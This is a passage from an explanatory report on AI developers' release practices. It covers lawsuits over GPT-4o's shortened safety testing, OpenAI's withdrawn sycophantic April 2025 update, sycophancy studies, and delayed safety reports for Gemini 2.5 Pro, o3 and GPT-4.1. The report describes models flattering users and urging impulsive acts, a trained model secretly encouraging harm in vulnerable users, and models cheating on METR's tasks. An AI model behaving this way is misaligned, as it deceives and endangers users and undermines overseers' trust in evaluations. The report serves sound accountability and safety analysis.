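The shortened week of testing drew much more attention once families began suing OpenAI over deaths. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They allege that Altman moved the launch forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, that the case would be about whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing.

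The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in November 2025. In a press release, Tech Justice Law alleged that OpenAI had "purposefully compressed months of safety testing into a single week", despite internal warnings that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic, or prone to flattering users and agreeing with them. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that the company spent one week on testing that required months, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

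Ten days later Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) again alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and cut months of tests to a week. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the case, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. In response to Florida, the company said that ChatGPT was no substitute for medical or mental health care and that OpenAI had continued to strengthen the chatbot's responses in sensitive situations. Neither statement addressed the launch date.

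The lawsuits repeat one another closely. Florida's complaint uses the Raines' phrase about making proper testing impossible, and both the Raine and Carrier complaints quote the Post's anonymous source on the launch party. Most of their allegations about that week come from press reports, though in several places they allege more than the press reported.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the Raines alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. Fortune's sources said only that OpenAI had scheduled the launch with Google in mind, which does not establish that OpenAI ever planned a later date. The complaint also cites "reports" for the claim that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned evaluation into a week. The Post and Fortune confirmed the short testing period but did not mention a plan for months of tests. Fortune's source said Murati refused the extra time. Altman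 may have refused it too, but the lawyers have not yet produced public evidence of this.

The complaint's account of resignations is even weaker. It says Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left as part of an exodus that the rushed launch had triggered, but the Post reported that he had been absent from the company since Altman's return the previous November. The complaint also cites "rushed and not very solid" safety work, quoting William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch. His remark may well describe OpenAI's habits, but it is not evidence about that week in May. Jan Leike, who led a safety team, did resign days after the launch, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

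None of these claims has yet been proved in court. The families' litigation is still growing. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, and by 1 December 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33 coordinated cases before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Both groups behind the seven suits of November 2025 are involved. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would free it from the stricter standards of product liability law. That question was still open at the start of December.

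Florida is pursuing its own case, separately from the eight states that sued in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix observed that many of the eight states' accusations resemble their earlier claims against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which Meta settled in August 2026. The rushed launch is therefore one part of a larger argument about products that harm their users.

### Would more time have prevented the alleged harms?

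If OpenAI had spent three months on the same catastrophic-risk tests, it would have had better estimates of GPT-4o's ability to help with hacking or weapons, change political opinions and act on its own. It would still have learned almost nothing about how the model responds to a suicidal teenager after months of daily conversation. The lawsuits are about self-harm and dependence, which the framework did not cover.

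The persuasion category came closest to testing whether people would come to depend on a chatbot. One of the framework's sample tests involved a long-running conversation with a digital "friend", but it was meant to test whether the friend could change someone's political views. Testing for dependence would have needed different questions and probably many more weeks.

OpenAI did test for self-harm content separately. Outside red-teamers had it on their list, and most of them held multi-turn conversations. The Raines' lawyers argue that the company's scored tests were too simple, citing figures OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o had scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions, apparently in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. Some of that drop may come from harder questions rather than longer conversations, but a failure rate of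 more than a quarter is still alarming. If OpenAI had used scored multi-turn tests, a few extra days might have been enough to find it.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that broke its rules after many messages. The company said it had learned this over time but did not say when. Bing Chat had shown a similar weakness in February 2023, so OpenAI had good reason to test for it before May 2024.

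OpenAI also saw early signs of attachment. It wrote in the system card that some early testers had used language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company judged these cases to be apparently benign and planned further study. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the voice feature announced that May prompted OpenAI's first study of the chatbot's effects on its users, so the company had no such research of its own to guide a release decision. OpenAI had not chosen to measure these effects, and a later launch would have changed that only if someone had used the time to design new tests. No public evidence shows that staff had planned a test of dependence and dropped it to meet the deadline.

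The dates weaken the causal claim further. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 and died almost eleven months after GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI had updated the model several times by then, so he was no longer using the version the preparedness team had tested. The lawyers themselves connect the steep rise in his use to new behaviour guidelines that OpenAI issued in February 2025. Alice Carrier's family says she expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times from January 2024 onward, a period that begins four months before GPT-4o's release.

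A long interval also counts against OpenAI, because the company had most of a year to run the missing tests on a product the public was already using. If GPT-4o's safeguards failed in long conversations throughout that time, OpenAI's decision to keep it available matters more than the week of tests before launch.

The lawyers also link the deadline to the harm through OpenAI's Model Spec, a rulebook for how its models should behave. OpenAI published it on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch. Under its rules, ChatGPT was to give distressed users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources. It was also not to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers allege in the complaint that these rules replaced a strict duty to refuse any discussion of suicide, and that they contradicted one another because OpenAI rushed them.

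The older guidelines, as quoted in the complaint, required the model to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't cover all discussion of suicide. The new rules were also a deliberate choice about how to treat people in distress, and there are reasonable arguments against abruptly ending a conversation with them. More testing might have shown that the model followed the instruction to keep talking more reliably than the instruction to protect the user. This is the most plausible way extra time could have helped, but only if OpenAI had tested long conversations.

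Commercial incentives may explain more than the deadline does. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries' investigation, as published in Khaleej Times, the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for its product team by April 2025. A company that rewards return visits may favour a warm, agreeable model however long it spends on tests. The Raines likewise allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o's memory, human-like manner and flattery to keep users engaged. Their claims of defective design do not depend on the length of the safety review, so a jury could accept them and still find that the hurried week in May had nothing to do with Adam's death.

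## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: a fault the tests did not cover

OpenAI ran its usual tests on an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, got mostly good results, and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided to withdraw it because ChatGPT had become excessively flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that when a user jokingly proposed a cafe for soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". OpenAI also acknowledged a more serious problem, that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

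OpenAI explained the failure twice. On 29 April, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that account "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second, published on 2 May, in which OpenAI described the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

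### The added reward for pleasing users

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it was correct, helpful and safe, and weighted each signal. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

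A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may give one because an answer was right or because it praised them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had each looked beneficial alone, but had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

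An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether to spend their savings on the cereal cafe. The candid answer explains why the cafe would probably fail, and the flattering one calls the idea bold. The candid answer gets 8 points from the primary signal and 1 from the approval signal, while the flattering answer gets 2 and 5. A second change to the training happens to halve the weight of the primary signal.

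| Reward used in training | Candid answer | Flattering answer | How often the trained model is candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | 8 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Approval signal added | 9 | 7 | 88% |
| Primary signal halved | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Both changes | 5 | 6 | 27% |

Engineers who tested either change alone would still see a candid answer about nine times in ten. The approval signal cuts the candid answer's lead by four points, so the candid answer stays ahead if its lead was six but falls behind if its lead was three.

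The percentages come from an idealised model of RLHF that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used to analyse the problem. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If β is 1 and the two answers start out equally likely, then

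P(candid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(candid) − r(flattering)))).

The result also depends on how often the model gave the flattering answer beforehand. If it did so only 1% of the time, the scores in the last row would raise that to just under 3%. Shapira and colleagues proved more generally that weak training increases sycophancy if, across questions in which the user holds a false belief, agreeing earns a higher average reward than correcting. Stronger training can increase sycophancy even when the average favours correction, if a few agreeing answers score very highly. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration.

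OpenAI published neither its scores nor its weights, so nobody outside the company can repeat this calculation for the real update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the employees who investigated the update concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

### What the testers noticed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation. They learned that engineers had made many versions of the update and chosen the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some users. Staff called the most successful version HH.

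HH still had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member said that HH had felt off. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated language.

OpenAI and three of its employees differ on how specific this warning was. The company wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that some thought the model "felt" slightly off. The employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Perhaps the team called the problem sycophancy in Slack but described it as a problem of tone in its formal feedback. If the employees are right, OpenAI's leaders had a clearer warning available than the company's account suggests.

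Even OpenAI's milder account is a serious admission. The company wrote that it had to choose between good test results and testers' subjective doubts, and that it launched the update because trial users had responded well. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec already prohibited it. Fortune quoted the rule: "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". Yet none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

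Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own when it launched HH. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot copies its user's mood or opinions, but had not added either to its release process. It therefore released the update with a known gap in its evaluation and against the advice of the people best placed to notice faults that the tests missed.

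### Why the trial on users missed the fault

OpenAI's trial was an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version. A large enough test can therefore reliably show that the new version caused a difference, but only in what the company measures. OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

All of these measures improve when a model becomes more helpful, but they can also improve when it becomes more flattering. If a new version loses one point of approval because its advice is worse and gains three because it praises people more, the test will show a gain of two points. Adding a million users would make that figure more precise but would not show that the advice got worse.

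Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran a similar comparison. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that compared the two chatbots on ratings and return visits would have released the sycophantic one.

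Another weakness of OpenAI's trial was that it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training reward. A model trained to earn approval will do well on a test of approval, so the trial could confirm that the training had worked as designed but was a poor check on whether the design was right.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), released five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users. In one experiment, the users described temptations such as drug use, and only 2% would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while still giving the others sensible advice. Existing tests often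 showed little or no increase in sycophancy. The users were artificial, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice, but a company looking only at average approval would be unlikely to notice it.

Several things may explain why trial users liked HH but the public complained about it within two days. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Flattery may also be pleasant at first but tiresome after many answers, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. After the launch, people could also compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was calling other users geniuses too.

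A/B tests can reveal sycophancy if the developer has a person or another model grade the answers for it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 later that year.

### Return visits as a measure of success

OpenAI had once paid little attention to how often people used its products. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, which he said was controversial at the time. By the April trial, his team was watching return visits closely, and four employees said users were more likely to return to HH each day. According to the Times, these figures outweighed Model Behavior's objection.

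OpenAI's account partly supports this, since "usage patterns" were among the results it looked at in such trials. When the Times asked about the measure, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended it, saying that the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and watched whether people returned because that showed ChatGPT was useful. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) had made the same argument that August, adding that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do.

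People return to useful products, but Cheng and colleagues found that they also return to flattering ones. In autumn 2024, OpenAI's own researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but either explanation gave OpenAI reason not to rely on frequent use as a sign that a chatbot is doing people good.

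*Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, published by The Wall Street Journal in December 2025, reported that OpenAI's reliance on user approval went well beyond this one update. According to the article, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model so much that engineers kept using the method, despite warnings from some staff against overusing it. A person who had worked on the model said the increase in daily users was "like a 'wow' bump" (quoted in Low, 2025).

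These reports rely largely on unnamed employees, but two newspapers found separate evidence that engagement mattered, and OpenAI does not deny tracking it. The evidence doesn't show that anyone knowingly accepted harm to users in exchange for growth, or link the date of the April update to a rival's launch. Evidence of competitive pressure is more direct in the months that followed. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Newsday reported that in December Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other products. According to the Journal, he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could benefit from such training again.

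### The rules OpenAI adopted afterwards

Withdrawing HH did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, its internal name for a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described on X as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding by returning to an older version. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt, a repair it later described as more limited than retraining.

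The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update, HH, can explain few of them, because it was available for only about five days and people had been writing to Altman about strangely intense conversations since March. The families' lawsuits over GPT-4o also concern much longer periods of use.

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and make these changes:

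- Approve the model's behaviour explicitly before every launch, and treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as launch-blocking, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good.
- Give more weight to hands-on testing before any users receive a model.
- In some cases, add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try the model and comment on it before launch.
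- Improve its fixed tests and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly that models follow the Model Spec.
- Announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, and explain the known limitations of the updates it announces.

Under the first rule, Model Behavior's doubts could have stopped HH in April even without a test score to support them. But OpenAI did not say how serious a doubt must be, who can insist on a delay, or what happens if product managers disagree with testers. The rule makes a delay easier to justify, but the same leaders could still read the same evidence and decide to launch.

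### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI first reported detailed results on sycophancy that August, with its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company graded answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

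This was a substantial improvement, although OpenAI designed both the reward and the tests. If the two used similar grading, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detected.

VentureBeat reported that complaints about GPT-5's coldness filled user forums within hours of its release. OpenAI soon made the model "warmer and friendlier", adding small touches such as "Good question". In its announcement, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It had now run the test it lacked in April, but it had also changed the model's personality again in response to what users liked. Some users remained attached to GPT-4o until OpenAI retired it in February 2026. By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026).

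OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT's 2026 default models have no section on sycophancy. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) instead reports on long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. These tests are closer to the most serious harms, but a model can pass them and still praise a bad business plan. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but readers of the cards cannot tell whether the gains of 2025 have lasted.

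An August 2026 update shows that release decisions still depend heavily on judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable replies in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies during its trials with real users, so it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to good results from a live trial than to a warning from another test. This time, the company had checked the trial for harmful replies instead of relying on users' approval, and it published the worse result.

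Independent tests show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies for social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a person's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose cases where the community had decided they were. On average, the models told the user they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

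A newer model can be more sycophantic than the one before it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for generation 2.5 and 1.48 for generation 3.0. The rise was statistically reliable but small, and the later fall only returned the score to about its starting level. An Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that Willison quoted in May 2026. Those two subjects were exceptions, and a single average across all conversations would have hidden them.

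Older tests have become too easy to separate current models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried several established kinds of question, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and 22 of its 24 results were 0%. It concluded that the test had reached its limit and used one for social sycophancy instead. Results can also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by sending each the same 1,000 prompts through its ordinary chat interface and through the API, the connection that software developers use. A researcher who tests only the API may therefore misjudge the chatbot that most people use.

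## Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, spring 2025: late safety reports and short outside tests

In the weeks before OpenAI released its flattering ChatGPT update, Google and OpenAI released more capable models, and critics objected to how little the public learned about their safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published no safety results for 22 days. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 with a system card on 16 April, but some testers reportedly had less than a week to test the model. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which came out the same week.

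### Gemini 2.5 Pro's report came in instalments

Google called the first version of the model "experimental". The table combines dates from TIME, Fortune, and a timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI's case against the company.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental without a model card |
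| 2 April | 8 | A spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, tells TechCrunch that there is no card because the release is experimental |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google expands the card to 17 pages, with results on dangerous capabilities |
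| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | Sixty British parliamentarians accuse Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, of breaking its promises |

The first card was much more informative about the model's abilities than about its risks. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compared the model with five rivals on twelve benchmarks. Its safety results were five automated scores, each given only as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For instance, violations of the content rules in text had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, but the card didn't include the starting rate, so the drop could have been from 5% to 1.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. Google also listed tests for severe risks among its evaluations but gave no results for them.

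### What Google had promised

In July 2023 Google and other developers had agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope", covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial tests. Only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier" were in scope.

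Google made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to be open about how they did so, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part.

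Neither document exempts experimental releases. Doshi argued that Google released such models in a limited way, collected feedback and improved them, and would publish a card at the full launch. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was already public in any ordinary sense. Days before she spoke, Google had given it to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, saying it wanted to get the model into "more people's hands asap". Google could hardly have argued that the model was too weak to count either, since it was advertising that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

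The Seoul text leaves Google slightly more room for interpretation because it doesn't define "deploying". In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, the parliamentarians answered that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. Their reading is better because assessing risks first is meant to protect the people who will be exposed to them, and calling a release experimental doesn't reduce the number of people exposed.

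Google's better defence, which it did not emphasise, was that neither document sets a deadline for publication, so a card published after 22 days breaks no written time limit. But under the White House commitments, companies should report the results of tests "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", and a company should already have those results when it releases the model. Google gave no safety reason for holding them back.

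PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of its commitment to assess risks, and of explicitly violating its commitment to explain the role of outsiders. The second charge is stronger, because the commitment included the words "if at all", so Google could have complied by saying that no government had tested the model before release. But Nolan and Kahn (2025) found in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google's spokesperson did not answer when asked whether British or American government evaluators had received the model.

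In August, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, only after the release on 25 March. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. Under the Seoul text, companies are to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so testing by the institute after release was not clearly a breach. Keeping quiet about it for five months is harder to defend. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google maintained that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI". That statement could be true even if the institute had no part in the decision to release.

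The British government had already been asked in Parliament about Google's compliance. In *Google*, the ministerial reply that July, Clark (2025) wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was talking with the major developers.

### Had Google finished its tests?

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for the thin first model card. Google might not have finished its safety tests, even three weeks after release, or it might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until a wider launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported both explanations and Google's reply that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

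In the first case, Google would not have known how dangerous its model was. In the second, it may have made a sound decision that nobody else could check.

Google's statements do not settle which happened. On 2 April its spokesperson said "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" had taken place before release. In assurance evaluations, staff outside the model's development team check mainly whether the model follows content rules. Google lists its tests for dangerous capabilities separately. In the April model card it included them among evaluations "held prior to release", but by the 9 May version it had removed those words and moved the tests to a separate section. The change may be ordinary editing.

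That section suggests another explanation, that Google did not think it needed to finish these tests before release. Its safety policy sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections, and lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next scheduled tests will stay below the critical level. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that tests of Gemini 2.0 had given the company confidence about Gemini 2.5. Google could therefore have relied on the Gemini 2.0 results when it released Gemini 2.5.

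Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The critical level for cyberattacks is help that makes a high-impact attack at least ten times cheaper. On a new hacking benchmark, the model solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level in the next few months, and it began testing more often and speeding up its protections.

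The card does not give the dates of those tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google knew of the alert when it released the model on 25 March. If it did, it waited about a month to publish the results.

Even the fuller card left out the outside testers' findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and reported only Google's internal results. Google's staff did not run open-ended assessments of chemical risks, although the outside testers covered chemistry.

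### o3: days for some testers

On 11 April, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said staff and outside groups had recently been given just days for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newspaper's sources said some o3 testers had less than a week, and attributed the rush to "competitive pressures" (quoted in Goldbach, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the rush "reckless".

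All these articles rely on the Financial Times, which cited eight anonymous sources. But OpenAI's reply did not amount to a denial. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that the company pointed to efficiency gains from automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

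The sources contrasted o3 with GPT-4, which was tested for six months. This somewhat exaggerates the decline in testing time, because the long gap between GPT-4's main training and its release left more time than usual for tests. Automation can also finish in hours what once took people weeks, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has written a test for. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities were discovered only after two months.

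The report also included criticism of how thorough the tests were. OpenAI had given testers "checkpoints", intermediate versions of models that it then developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models for misuse. In this kind of test, which requires special data and outside experts, testers train a copy of a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, to see what a determined attacker might achieve. OpenAI replied that no standard required such tests and that it disclosed its methods. Its safety report on o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, gave a result of this kind for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

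METR published its results for o3 on release day and called them "preliminary", as it had its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier that month. It had been more explicit about the limits of its work on o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. That model did no better on METR's tasks than the best public models, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. It had spent about ten days on the tests, and many of the failures it saw looked fixable.

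A short test can underestimate a model because testers may not have time to fix problems in the test setup. Suppose an AI agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, and half of its 60 failures come from such problems, such as a broken tool. If the testers had time to fix them, the agent might solve as many as 70. Testers who run out of time can report that it solves at least 40, but someone deciding whether the model is safe to release needs to know the most it can do. Scores can also be too high. In June 2025 METR described increasingly clear cases of models cheating on its tasks to get impossibly good results, and testers also need time to find this cheating.

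### GPT-4.1: no system card

OpenAI said it would not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. In Google's May comparison, for example, GPT-4.1 answered 66.3% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, against 83.3% for o3 and 84.0% for the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Whether the White House commitments covered GPT-4.1 depends on what "current industry frontier" means. The text names GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples, and GPT-4.1 was stronger than the models of 2023. But "current" suggests the standard rises as models improve. If so, GPT-4.1 fell below it and OpenAI did not break its commitments.

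However, OpenAI's argument is a weak reason for publishing nothing about safety. The company advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had rated a medium risk. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that without a report, outsiders could not know whether the new model had crossed a higher threshold. Many faults also have little to do with whether a model is at the frontier. For example, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew later that month was harmful because it flattered people, which a less capable model could also do.

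### What a missing report can show

A missing report is evidence that tests were unfinished, but it is weaker evidence if companies often publish late after finishing their tests. OpenAI had also published GPT-4o's system card late. In February 2025 it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long answers, and published the report 22 days later, although it said it had done "rigorous safety testing".

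Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 100 releases have unfinished tests and that 18 of those 20 lack a report on the day. Of the 80 releases with finished tests, 24 also lack one. Of the 42 releases without a report, 18 then have unfinished tests, so a missing report raises the chance of unfinished tests from 20% to about 43%. That is a good reason to question the company, but it does not prove that the tests were unfinished.

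An outsider also cannot tell from a missing report whether the results were good or bad. METR's comparison of safety policies notes that OpenAI found versions of Deep Research without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Nobody could have inferred that from the delay in reporting. A missing report does show that the company released its product while asking the public to take its word about safety.

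A report published on time can still leave out how long the testers had. The parliamentarians therefore asked Google to name each model's outside testers, give the exact dates of their work, and provide a timetable for future reports. Some laws now require safety reports, and Google has become quicker to publish its own. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, the day the model came out.

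### Outside access in 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some evaluators were getting far less time with models before release, while computing costs rose and the models became harder to measure.

METR had much closer access for its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence. The report covered the risk that AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies, not whether a chatbot was ready for release. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could decide which of the unpublished evidence it made public, so the public report may leave out evidence that METR saw.

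## Grok, 2025–2026: safety limits added after public failures

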